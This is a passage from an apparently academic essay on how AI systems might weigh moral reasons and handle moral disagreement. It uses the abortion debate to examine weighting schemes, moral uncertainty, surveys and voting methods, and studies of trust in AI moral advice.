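The second scale favours neither side of the debate. Marquis could give the loss of the fetus's future a requiring weight of 100, which would forbid abortion unless the woman stood to lose something comparable. Someone who thinks an early fetus gives a woman an excellent reason to continue the pregnancy, but never a duty to, could enter a justifying weight of 100 and a requiring weight of 0. Thomson's conclusion also fits if the violinist's need has a low requiring weight, but a programmer would need her argument to justify that number.

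Some philosophers also use requiring weight to decide which of two permissible acts is better. On this view, if *w* is 5, continuing the pregnancy is better than ending it, by 5 to 2, although both are permissible. Many defenders of abortion would reject that ranking. They could instead rank permissible acts by a third kind of weight, as other philosophers do, but the programmer would then have to justify one more number.

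Real choices often have more than two options. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines Tucker's scales precisely enough for a program to use, and compares the options in pairs. An option is permissible only if it passes every comparison, and a reason can have different weights in different pairs. In the paper's example, you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and you pass the burning building on your way there. You may stand and watch rather than save the child, because you would avoid the burns. But you may not stand and watch rather than go to the café, because you avoid the burns either way, so they no longer count, and the promise has a requiring weight of 25.

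Similarly, avoiding nine months of pregnancy is a reason to have an abortion rather than continue the pregnancy, but it is not a reason to raise the child rather than place it for adoption. People make adjustments like this without noticing, and a program can make them too if someone has specified which reasons apply to which pairs of options.

Sergio Tenenbaum objects that reasons with more justifying than requiring weight would let a person switch arbitrarily between options. Beth could decide on Monday to continue her pregnancy and on Tuesday to end it, and the weights would permit both decisions. Chambers could reply that Monday's decision gave Beth a new reason, which a program could include on Tuesday.

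The difficulty with optional acts is therefore a fault in one design, not a limit on computers. It does not arise in the same form for language models, because they can write that both choices are permissible. But a model could write this without having weighed anything.

### When totals mislead

A program with two scales still has to combine several reasons into a total. If it adds them up, it can count the same thing twice. For example, if Beth says she would lose her job and her income, the program might add two weights for what is mostly one loss. Reasons can also weaken each other. In an example from John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear.

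The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that everyone rejects simple addition because of such cases. Tucker replies that the program should add only fundamental reasons that do not overlap, after adjusting each for its context. In Horty's example, heat and rain matter only because they affect how miserable the run would be. This is a good reply to the example, but it assumes that we can tell which reasons are fundamental. Lee and George, Warren, and Marquis would each give a different list.

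Shelly Kagan found a subtler mistake in 1988 and called it the additive fallacy. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Brown's *The Significance of Value Additivity* suggests that the most famous argument of this kind comes from James Rachels. Rachels imagined two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. One drowns the boy in the bath, while the other finds him drowning and watches. Their conduct seems equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

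If he was right, critics of Thomson cannot object that abortion kills whereas unplugging the violinist only lets him die. But the argument assumes that if a factor makes no difference in one pair of cases, it makes no difference in any other. This follows if each factor adds a fixed amount to a total, but may not if factors combine in another way.

Suppose the reason against killing someone has a weight of 10 and the reason against letting him die has a weight of 4. Both weights are multiplied by 1 if he is innocent, and by 0 if he is trying to murder you and you have no other way to stop him. In the second case, both reasons fall to 0, so pushing him off a cliff is no worse than failing to warn him about the edge. Someone who tested only cases of self-defence would wrongly conclude that killing is never worse than letting die, because they would miss the difference between the two when the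 person is innocent.

This mistake is easy to build into a program, but philosophers made it long before they wrote programs. Researchers can also make it if they change one detail of a story, find that a language model's verdict stays the same, and conclude that the model ignores that detail in every story.

### A proof about sums

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling gives a mathematical argument against adding up reasons. In his model, each relevant fact has a value of 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The program multiplies each value by the fact's weight and adds the results. The act is permissible if the total is above 0.

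Someone might think that abortion is permissible if the pregnancy threatens the woman's life or resulted from rape, and that either fact alone is enough. If these facts have weights *a* and *b*, the total is *a* − *b* when only the first is present and *b* − *a* when only the second is present. Both totals must be above 0. But they add up to 0, which two numbers above 0 cannot do, so no weights can represent this view.

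The programmer could let an act pass with a total of exactly 0. Equal weights would then represent this view, but the program could no longer represent cases in which two facts are sufficient only together. Suppose the same person thinks that neither poverty nor poor health alone justifies an abortion, but that both together do. When only one is present, the totals are again *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*. Both now have to be below 0, which is impossible for the same reason. Keeling concludes that a sum can represent either kind of case, but not both.

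One set of weights could represent both opinions if one side had a reason that applied in every case. Suppose absent facts count for 0 and the reason against ending any pregnancy has a weight of 5. A threat to the woman's life and rape each have a weight of 6, so either outweighs it. Poverty and poor health each have a weight of 3, so they outweigh it only together.

Keeling considers adding a constant but objects that it would be an extra reason that nobody notices when deliberating, and that its size would have to change from case to case. The first objection is weak for abortion, because anyone who thinks that a fetus provides a reason against ending a pregnancy will think that it does so in every case, and will notice it. The constant in this example also stays the same in both kinds of case. Keeling says that his proof does not cover cases with unbalanced background reasons, such as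 these.

Adding a constant does not help if an act is right only when exactly one of two facts is present. Keeling imagines a bomb that goes off if its two switches are in opposite positions. Both switches are now up, and two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different one. You should panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards, but not if both do. No weighted sum gives this result. The problem has been familiar in machine learning since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert discussed it for very simple neural networks.

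The solution is to calculate in two steps. The program first checks whether at least one villain got through and whether both did, then subtracts the second answer from the first. A language model has many layers of such steps, so the proof does not limit what it can represent. GenEth also avoids the problem, because its principles can contain alternative clauses, each with several conditions. People are not restricted to sums either. Keeling's argument therefore applies only to programs that just add, and even those can represent many ordinary opinions about abortion.

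### Facts that change their force

Jonathan Dancy defends holism, the view that the same fact can be a strong reason in one case, a weak one in another and no reason at all in a third. A fact can even count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, someone's enjoyment of an activity is usually a reason to help him do it, but if he enjoys humiliating people, his enjoyment is a reason not to help.

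Suppose Beth's partner wants her to end the pregnancy. If he would be raising the child with her, his wish gives her something to consider. If he has threatened to hurt her unless she agrees, his wish may give her no reason to end it, though the threat may give her reasons of another kind.

A program can represent many changes like this with the amplifiers, attenuators and undercutters of a normative graph. The threat would undercut the reason from the partner's wish. But in the graphs that Alcaraz and colleagues use, each reason is permanently for or against an act, so the programmer would have to enter a fact that can count either way as two separate reasons. Tucker (2023) argues in *A Holist Balance Scale* that scales can account for context in general.

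Dancy goes further and accepts particularism, the view that the effects of context are too varied for any finite set of principles to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this step doubtful, and it seems possible for context to matter in patterned ways. But if Dancy is right, nobody could ever finish the graph or a book of moral principles.

Particularism, like Lindemann's point about exceptions, is a bigger problem for GenEth than for language models, which learn from enormous numbers of examples. But a language model might learn that people discussing abortion often mention a partner's wishes and still not learn when those wishes should count.

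### Values with no common measure

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that one side's reasons sometimes neither outweigh the other's nor equal them. For example, someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in law may think neither is better. If the careers were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for being a philosopher would settle the choice, but for most people it would not. Raz considers such options incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks we can still compare them, and calls them "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal.

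If Beth's reasons for continuing and for ending her pregnancy are on a par, both choices are permissible, and a small extra reason on one side, such as a slightly cheaper flat, will not change that. Parity could therefore also explain how abortion could be optional. But Tucker argues in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* that parity cannot replace the two kinds of weight. In Tucker's example, someone is permitted to buy a car even though giving the money to an effective charity would be better, so the two options are not on a par. Someone who thinks that continuing an unwanted pregnancy is admirable but not required needs the two kinds of weight for the same reason.

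Programs can represent parity roughly by using ranges. Suppose Beth's reasons for ending the pregnancy weigh between 5 and 9 and her reasons for continuing it weigh between 6 and 8. The ranges overlap, so neither side clearly outweighs the other, even if a small improvement adds 0.1 to one of them. The program cannot help her decide beyond this point. Chang thinks that a person in this position can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it, which resembles Chambers's account of deciding to have a child. A program cannot make that commitment for her.

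Several writers have asked whether the values at stake in abortion can be weighed at all. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre sets out three arguments about abortion. One starts from a woman's right over her own body, another from the thought that a person cannot wish their own mother had aborted them, and the third from the claim that an embryo is an innocent human being. He thinks that each conclusion follows from its premises but that we have no rational way to weigh one argument's premises against another's.

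MacIntyre blames this on modern culture, which he thinks has inherited pieces of older moral traditions without the shared beliefs that once connected them. He thinks a living tradition could solve the problem by supplying a common standard. If he is right, a language model trained on our arguments will have learned all three sets of premises but, like its readers, will have no standard for choosing between them.

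John Rawls was more confident. In a footnote to *Political Liberalism* (1993), he considered three political values: due respect for human life, the orderly reproduction of society over time, and the equality of women. He wrote that any reasonable balance of these would give a woman a qualified right to end her pregnancy in the first three months, because women's equality is overriding at that stage. Michael Sandel objected that we cannot know that equality prevails until we decide whether the fetus has full moral status. Robert George, Lee's co-author, also denied that Rawls had shown opponents of abortion to be unreasonable.

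Rawls later explained that he meant the footnote as an opinion, not an argument. He was also writing about what the law should allow, not about whether abortion is wrong. Still, the footnote illustrates how little a list of values settles, since a programmer could enter Rawls's three values and get either answer, depending on the weights.

Chief Justice John Roberts rejected this kind of weighing in *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020). The US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that required doctors who perform abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. Four justices weighed the law's benefits against its burdens. Roberts voted with them because the Court had struck down a nearly identical Texas law four years earlier, but he denied that anyone could "objectively assign weight to such imponderable values". He quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that such comparisons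 are like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

Roberts preferred to ask only whether the law put a substantial obstacle in the way of women seeking abortions. The Court abandoned that test in 2022 when it overruled *Roe v. Wade*, but his doubt about weighing does not depend on it. The doubt applies to judges as much as to machines. It is more convincing for judges, who have to justify their weights to people who do not share them, than for a woman making her own decision. She may have to compare her health, her plans and the life of the fetus, but she can do so without claiming that everyone must weigh them as she does.

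A person can compare reasons without assigning them numbers. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) quotes the philosopher Carl Wellman, who compared weighing reasons to judging the weight of objects by holding them in your hands. You can be confident that one stone is heavier than another without knowing what either weighs. Language models are not given numerical weights for reasons either. The billions of numbers in them that engineers call weights are settings that determine what text the model produces. Arguments about incomparable values cannot settle whether anything inside a model resembles holding two reasons and comparing them, because that depends on how the model works.

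### Whether a computer could finish

Some critics argue that computers cannot reason morally, no matter how their designers represent reasons. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, bases such an argument on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, you could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist.

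Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned three commitments from examples: to destroy military targets, to minimise harm to bystanders and to respect international law. As it approaches an airbase, civilians gather around the target. The drone has to reconsider, and if its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike without having decided to. Turing's proof implies that no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone would reach a decision. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, and concludes that machines which learn their principles from examples cannot be moral agents.

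The conclusion does not follow, because Turing ruled out only a checker that works for every program. Programmers can often prove that a particular program will stop. Alcaraz and colleagues allow only finite graphs without loops, so the calculation of weights always ends. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, and its operators can limit the length of the answer, so it will stop, though possibly before it has finished the argument. An engineer could also program the drone to abandon the strike if it had not reached a decision in time.

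Passamonti also asserts, without argument, that a human operator would always decide. People freeze in emergencies, and a woman who cannot decide whether to end a pregnancy may remain undecided until it is too late. If moral agency requires deciding in all circumstances, many people are not moral agents.

A more modest claim is that moral reasoning is intractable, meaning that a computer could finish it in principle but would take far too long. Stenseke (2023), cited by Passamonti, argues for this from the huge number of possible combinations of choices. Fifty facts that can each be present or absent do make more than a quadrillion combinations. But a program can judge one case without examining them all, and Alcaraz and colleagues' algorithm estimated its weights without using them all. Tracing every consequence of an act would be much harder, and people cannot do that either.

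*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats this as a limit on every finite agent, human or artificial. An agent can consider more individuals and the relations between them, which the paper calls breadth, or follow the consequences further, which it calls depth. With limited time and computing power, more of one means less of the other. One friend advising Beth might think about her partner, parents and other children over the next year, while another thinks only about Beth but looks twenty years ahead. They could give different advice even though they share the same values.

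Some disagreements about particular pregnancies may well be like this. The dispute between Lee and Warren is not, because neither would change sides after thinking about more people or a longer period. Kanwal and colleagues say that they do not argue for any particular moral values, but their ideal standard makes some large assumptions. It measures the value of a course of action as

*M* = *U*₀ + *γU*₁ + *γ*²*U*₂ + …

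where *U*ₜ is the total welfare at time *t*, including the effects of relations between individuals, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later welfare count for less. Someone has to decide which individuals to include before the calculation starts, so the moral status of the fetus is an input.

The result also depends on the choice of *γ*. If each step is a year and *γ* is 0.97, welfare forty years from now counts for only about 30% as much as welfare today. Marquis's argument depends on the value of those later years, so he would ask why they should count for less. Thomson could object that the formula has no separate place for a woman's right to refuse the use of her body. A faster computer could calculate *M* more accurately, but that would not answer either objection.

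## Moral uncertainty, expert opinion and votes as answers to disagreement

Even if no calculation can show whether Marquis or Thomson is right, designers of AI systems have to decide what a system should do when its users disagree about morality. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, sorts the proposals into three kinds. A designer can choose a moral theory for the system to apply, look for a fair compromise among the people its decisions affect, or treat what those people believe as evidence about which moral view is true.

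It is usually obvious how to handle other disagreements. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, one of them is right, and each opinion is some evidence. If Carla and Dan are planning a holiday together, and she wants to ski but he wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, so they need a compromise. Robinson assumes that there are moral facts, which makes a dispute about abortion look like the one about the cinema. But people who disagree about abortion also have to share a country, so they may need a compromise too, as Carla and Dan do.

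Robinson thinks that applying a theory is the weakest approach, because the disagreement is often about which theory is true. Relying on principles that everyone already accepts, such as human rights, would not settle the abortion debate either. Most people on both sides accept a right to life and a right to control one's own body, but they disagree about whether a fetus has the first and how much the second allows.

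### Acting without knowing which view is true

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is true, rather than about the facts. Beth could know everything her doctor knows about pregnancy and still be unsure whether her fetus has full moral status.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that someone who is morally uncertain should handle that uncertainty as she would any other. They compare it to speeding round a blind corner. The road is probably empty, but the driver should slow down anyway, because hitting someone would be terrible and slowing down would delay her by only a minute.

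Their rule is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is true. For each option, you multiply its choiceworthiness on each view by your confidence in that view and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose that ending a pregnancy is a wrong of size 100 if the fetus has full moral status, and no wrong at all if it does not. Suppose also that being made to continue is a harm of size 10 to the woman in either case. If *p* is the probability that the fetus has full status, ending the pregnancy has an expected value of −100*p* and continuing it has a value of −10. Continuing is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than 0.1.

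| Probability of full status | Ending the pregnancy | Continuing it | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | −10 | Ending |
| 0.1 | −10 | −10 | Neither |
| 0.3 | −30 | −10 | Continuing |

With these numbers, a woman who is 70% sure that the fetus lacks full status should still continue the pregnancy. Ted Lockhart similarly held in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) that not having an abortion is the reasonable choice in the vast majority of cases, and that much of the philosophical debate about abortion is therefore unnecessary for practical purposes. Pope John Paul II had gone further in 1995, when he wrote that the "mere probability" that a human person is involved would justify an absolute prohibition.

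One rule is to follow whichever view is most likely to be true, but the result depends on how we count theories, which MacAskill and colleagues consider a fatal problem. Suppose Beth gives a 40% chance to Warren's view, on which she may end the pregnancy, and a 60% chance to the view that abortion is as wrong as killing an adult. Under this rule, she should continue the pregnancy. She then learns that philosophers defend the second view in two ways, and splits her 60% equally between Lee and George's defence and Marquis's. Warren's view is now the most likely of the three, so under the same rule she may end the pregnancy, although she is still 60% confident that doing so would be wrong.

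Beth could avoid it by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, but that would ignore how much is at stake. In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) imagines Frank, the dean of a medical school, who must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is fine. Six think plan A is fine too, but the other four think it would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Most of his committee would permit this, but he seems not to care enough about the risk of doing something terrible.

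### How strong the argument from risk is

Moller's own argument does not need exact numbers. It begins with how easily someone could be wrong to reject the arguments against abortion. For example, one objection to Marquis is that an early fetus is not the same individual as the later child, because no memories or intentions connect them. This objection fails if people are fundamentally living organisms, and philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries.

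Moller also doubts that we can rely on our reactions to Thomson's violinist. Suppose you have spent your life savings on a Persian carpet, and in the middle of nowhere you meet a stranger who will bleed to death unless he can use the carpet to stop the bleeding. Nearly everyone thinks you must let him ruin it. Our reactions seem to depend partly on whether we see the people involved as sharing one emergency, and it is unclear whether that should matter. Thomson could answer that a carpet is not a body. That is a good reply to this example, but it doesn't show that our reactions to the violinist are reliable.

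People can know all the facts and still make moral errors. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships before he became an abolitionist. He saw the cruelty of the trade first-hand and later wondered why it had not horrified him at the time.

Moller concludes from these premises that most women considering an abortion have a moral reason against it, "probably not a weak one", which other reasons can outweigh. Its strength depends on how likely abortion is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much of a burden continuing the pregnancy would be for the woman, and how responsible she is for facing the choice. So the argument is weaker after rape than after unprotected sex. It is also weaker if continuing the pregnancy would itself carry a moral risk.

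This conclusion is much more modest than Lockhart's and better supported. Moller objects that Lockhart counts only moral reasons, so a woman who finds the case against abortion unconvincing could reply that her other reasons are much stronger. He also warns against applying the argument to the law. A woman who avoids a moral risk bears the burden herself, but a legislator who bans abortion imposes it on others, which would be a serious wrong if abortion is permissible.

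Moller thinks that in most cases nearly all the moral risk lies on the side of abortion, because hardly anyone believes that women are required to have one. MacAskill and colleagues reply that several views count against having a child. Some people think that the world is overpopulated, that another person would do too much environmental damage, or that life is usually bad for those who live it. Others think that we must give far more to the global poor, and pregnancy takes time and money that could go to them. Some views instead strengthen the case for continuing a pregnancy, because they treat creating a happy person as good.

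Moller answers that the risk on the other side would be comparable only if having a child were about as wrong as killing an innocent person, and few of these views imply that it is. But several smaller risks could add up, so a program would have to include them.

Thomson's argument also affects the probability. Abortion is a wrong of size 100 only if the fetus has full status and killing it is unjust even though it depends on the woman's body. If Beth thinks there is a 30% chance of the first, and a 30% chance of the second given the first, the probability of the wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which is just below the threshold. Marquis would object that abortion could be the same wrong for a reason that does not depend on status, and Beth would have to raise her probability to account for the chance that he is right.

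### Comparing wrongs across moral views

The threshold is the burden of continuing the pregnancy divided by the size of the possible wrong. A natural reference point for the 100 is the wrongness of killing an adult. Opponents of abortion often say that abortion is equally wrong, and its defenders agree about how wrong killing an adult is.

The 10 is harder to justify. Someone who sees an unwanted pregnancy as a grave violation of a woman's body might put the harm of being made to continue at 60, which raises the threshold to 0.6. Someone who thinks nine months is a small burden compared with a life might put it at 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.01. If Beth thinks there is a 30% chance that her fetus has full status, the calculation favours ending the pregnancy at the first threshold and continuing it at the second. People who disagree about abortion are likely to disagree about these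 numbers too.

Sometimes two moral views do not share a scale. Suppose ordinary morality treats killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, and Beth begins to suspect that the two are equally bad. She could mean that letting someone die is as bad as she used to think killing was. In that case, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, the most important moral fact about her pregnancy might be that the same time and money could save strangers' lives. Or she could mean that killing is only as bad as she used to think letting someone die was, in which case her doubt hardly affects the decision.

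A critic might call such comparisons meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Beth's two suspicions are different moral views, and that she can give some probability to each. This is a reasonable answer, but the view with the bigger numbers will then usually determine the result. If the possible wrong had a size of a million instead of 100, a probability of one in 100,000 would reach the threshold. They call this problem fanaticism and set it aside when they discuss abortion. They conclude that moral uncertainty does not by itself show that abortion is inappropriate, because the answer depends on how likely the various views are and how their scales compare.

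Harman objects to the whole approach because, if what a person should do depends on how confident she is in various moral views, someone whose upbringing left her certain of a vicious view would seem to be right to act on it. In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) answers that the rule should use the probabilities that her evidence supports, rather than how confident she feels. The rule then describes her best attempt at doing what she really has reason to do. This reply deals with the vicious upbringing, but a program that advised Beth would have to estimate how strongly the evidence supports Lee and George, and philosophers disagree about that as well.

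The rule also shares the single scale's fault of permitting both options only when their scores tie. Moller avoids this by holding that the burdens of pregnancy make it permissible for a woman to have an abortion, but never obligatory.

### Building uncertainty into a machine

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed that engineers should design machines to be fundamentally uncertain about morality. Such a machine would assume that some moral theory is correct, give each candidate theory a probability, and give some weight to each theory's judgements when it acts. Bogosian saw this as a direct response to disagreement, since the engineers would not have to agree on a theory first.

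They would still have to agree on the probabilities. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) takes them from data about people. It represents a society's moral diversity as a small number of classes, each with its own moral preferences, and uses them to model the machine's uncertainty. If 30% of a population belonged to a class that treated abortion as killing, the machine could give that view a weight of 0.3, but this would measure how common the view is rather than how likely it is to be true.

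Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to treating disagreement as uncertainty about a single correct theory. On his view, several conflicting positions can be morally acceptable in the same case, because morality is complex. He also criticises systems that score each action from several moral perspectives and add up the scores, because people often notice something while deliberating that changes what they thought they were scoring. If Yaacov is right, Bogosian's machine selects a winner in cases that may not have one. However, Lee and George do not regard Warren's position as acceptable, and Warren would say the same of theirs, so for them, at least, the disagreement is about which view is correct.

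### What philosophers and the public think

If opinions are evidence, those of people who study ethics might seem the best place to start. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey of English-speaking philosophers around the world, run by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group, 1,785 responded. Among those who answered the question on abortion, about 82% accepted or leaned towards the view that it is permissible, and about 13% the view that it is impermissible.

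The wording, given in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, specified the first trimester and "no special circumstances", so the result does not cover abortion at seven months or after rape. Abortion was one of the additional questions, which the organisers planned to put to at least a sixth of the respondents, so not all 1,785 answered it. In a separate survey that 824 bioethicists completed, 87% said abortion was ethically permissible.

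An 82% majority isn't the consensus that the Andersons' rule against deciding contested questions requires. About one philosopher in eight takes the other side, and some of them have published careful arguments that their opponents still discuss. By contrast, a biologist who denied that mammals have hearts would have no argument that her colleagues needed to answer.

A majority is also weaker evidence if its members did not reach their views independently. According to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, the respondents came mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia, and many of them will have read the same articles in the same kind of department. Moller suspects a lack of political diversity. When he presented his argument about moral risk, audiences were consistently more receptive if the main example was vegetarianism than if it was abortion. That is a reason to discount the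 82% somewhat, but it does not show that the majority is wrong, since philosophers' political leanings might come from the arguments they have studied.

The public is much more divided, at least between countries. In 2023 and 2024, the Pew Research Center asked people in 27 countries and territories whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases. A median of 71% said it should, but support ranged from 95% in Sweden to 8% in Nigeria. When Pew asked about morality rather than the law, in 40 countries in 2013, a median of 56% called abortion morally unacceptable, 15% called it acceptable and 12% said it was not a moral issue. The results depend heavily on the question and on who answers it, and because the two surveys covered different countries a decade apart, they do not show that people changed their minds.

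A designer could get opposite results from the philosophers' survey alone. If she held a vote, "permissible" would win by 82 to 13. If she instead treated the 13% as a 0.13 probability that abortion is a wrong of size 100, ending a pregnancy would score −13 and continuing it −10, so the machine would advise against abortion. This assumes a lot, since the survey did not ask how wrong abortion was, and the advice would reverse if continuing scored −14 instead of −10. Still, the choice between counting votes and treating them as evidence can matter more than the opinions.

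Robinson thinks designers should choose the method with the least moral risk, but admits that this does not clearly favour any of the three kinds of method. People can disagree about the method as well as about abortion. A designer could hold a vote on whether voting is the right method, but she eventually has to assume something that not everyone accepts.

### Asking millions of people

The largest attempt to collect moral opinions for use in machines is the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, killing different people or animals in each case, and visitors choose the outcome they prefer. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that the site had gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

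Visitors generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues argued that public opinion matters even if experts agree, because people who reject a car's ethics will not buy the car. That is a good reason for a manufacturer to know what the public thinks, but it does not show that the decisions people accept are right.

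Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned such answers into a voting system in 2018, using data from about 1.3 million visitors. It works in four steps:

1. People choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. The system estimates how much weight each person gives to features such as the number of children or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
3. It averages everyone's weights to make a single model of the group.
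4. When a new dilemma arises, it uses this model to pick the outcome that the group would probably choose in a vote.

Nobody has to be available to vote, and the system can decide almost instantly. But averaging people's weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three people weight a feature at 3, −1 and −1, where a positive number favours swerving. Two of the three would rather not swerve, but the average is about 0.3, so the system swerves. Some people would welcome this because it gives more influence to those whose choices show a strong preference, while others would object that it overrides the majority.

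An equivalent system for abortion would have a more basic problem, because people disagree about whether a fetus matters. Visitors to the Moral Machine agree that the people in front of the car matter, and can imagine being any of them. For abortion, as with contractualism, someone would have to decide whether to count the fetus's interests before the voting began.

### Correcting the voters first

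Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg want to improve people's judgements before combining them. Their paper *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) starts with a surgeon who had to decide at three in the morning which of his patients should receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. An AI system might predict what he would have decided if he had been rested, informed and impartial.

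The researchers begin by surveying people about which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They remove duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the list. In early results, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not matter. Almost all agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should matter. Participants were divided about criminal records and the number of dependants.

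The researchers then construct conflicts, such as a choice between a younger patient who drinks heavily and an older one who does not, and ask participants which patient should get the kidney. Participants can choose to flip a coin, which helps to show which differences they consider too small to matter. A machine-learning system uses the answers to model each person's judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not expect simple weights to be enough. For example, having five children may count in a patient's favour, but not if he has been convicted of abusing them.

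The next step is to correct participants' judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias. To measure the effect of ignorance, the researchers could give participants different amounts of information and see whether their answers change. To measure confusion, they could describe patients by three, six or nine features. To reduce bias, they can leave out race and similar features, and check whether a patient's postcode reintroduces the same bias. The system would use all this to predict what each person would say without these errors. The researchers could then combine the individual models into one for a group, though they are not sure how best to do this. They call the method Artificial Improved Democracy.

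Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, and a 1976 study supported his claim. Better information could also improve some opinions about abortion, since people on both sides hold false beliefs about its medical risks and how a fetus develops.

Correcting ignorance and confusion would not remove the main disagreement about abortion. Lee, George, Warren and Thomson are well informed and understand one another's views. Deciding what counts as bias would be even harder. Nearly everyone agrees that a patient's race is irrelevant to who gets a kidney, so the researchers can remove its influence without taking sides. Opponents of abortion think that caring less about a being because it is small and undeveloped is a prejudice like racial bias, while defenders think that its development is what matters. A survey like the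 one on kidneys would list the moral status of the fetus as a controversial feature, and the method has no way to take it off that list.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat corrected opinions only as evidence of whether an act is right or wrong, not as what makes it so. They say the surgeon would still decide, but if the system's answer differed from his, he would have a reason to stop and think again.

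### When the majority is wrong

Votes face the same objection as the Andersons' reliance on experts, because majorities, like experts, have approved of slavery. Robinson argues that voters may also lack expertise. A vote on the laws of physics would produce a folk physics full of mistakes, and a vote on ethics might produce an equally inaccurate folk morality.

Correcting the voters might not have helped. Newton knew the facts when he was a slave trader, and he was not obviously confused. He later wrote that custom, example and interest had blinded him. A method that removed the effects of self-interest might have changed his mind, but the researchers would first have had to recognise his self-interest as the problem, in a society where many people shared it.

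The philosopher Iason Gabriel replies in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can accept despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true morality. He argues that people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value, and that nobody should simply impose theirs on everyone else. Voting is one possible way to choose the principles. Another is to ask, as Rawls did, what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. A slave-owning majority could not have defended slavery this way, because anyone behind the veil might turn out to be a slave.

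This is a strong answer to the objection about slavery, but it is harder to apply to abortion. If the people behind the veil might turn out to be fetuses, they have a powerful reason to choose principles that protect fetuses, but if they know they have already been born, they have much more reason to protect pregnant women. Whether to include fetuses is again the question of their moral status. Robinson's discussion assumes for simplicity that we already know whom a decision affects, and with abortion we do not.

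Gabriel's approach may work better for deciding how an AI system should talk about abortion than for deciding whether abortion is wrong. Someone who didn't know which side she was on might want a system that explained both sides accurately and didn't push users toward either. But some opponents of abortion think that treating it as an open question already concedes too much, and some defenders think the same about treating access to it as an open question.

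### Whether people trust moral advice from machines

A fair system would be of little use if nobody trusted its advice, or if people trusted it for bad reasons. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) first compared moral explanations by an early ChatGPT model with explanations by ordinary Americans. People rated the model's explanations as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. In a second study, the researchers asked a later model, GPT-4o, to answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated its advice slightly higher than Appiah's.

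Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Across four studies, 2,604 participants trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI system than from a person. They expected machines to be utilitarian, and they distrusted any adviser, human or artificial, who recommended sacrificing some people for the greater good. Even those who agreed with a machine's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

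The two results are compatible. Dillion and colleagues mainly measured how good people thought the advice was, whereas Myers and Everett measured how people felt about an adviser they knew to be a machine. Someone can admire a well-written answer and still be wary of where it came from. Both studies recruited participants in the first few years after ChatGPT appeared, and people's wariness may fade as they get used to asking language models for advice.

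Neither study shows whether the advice was right. A clear, sympathetic answer will probably get high ratings, at least from people who already agree with it, whether it tells Beth that abortion is permissible or wrong. Appiah's readers can look up his other columns and books to see how he thinks. To learn how a language model reaches its moral verdicts, researchers have to change the details of a case and see whether the verdicts change for good reasons.

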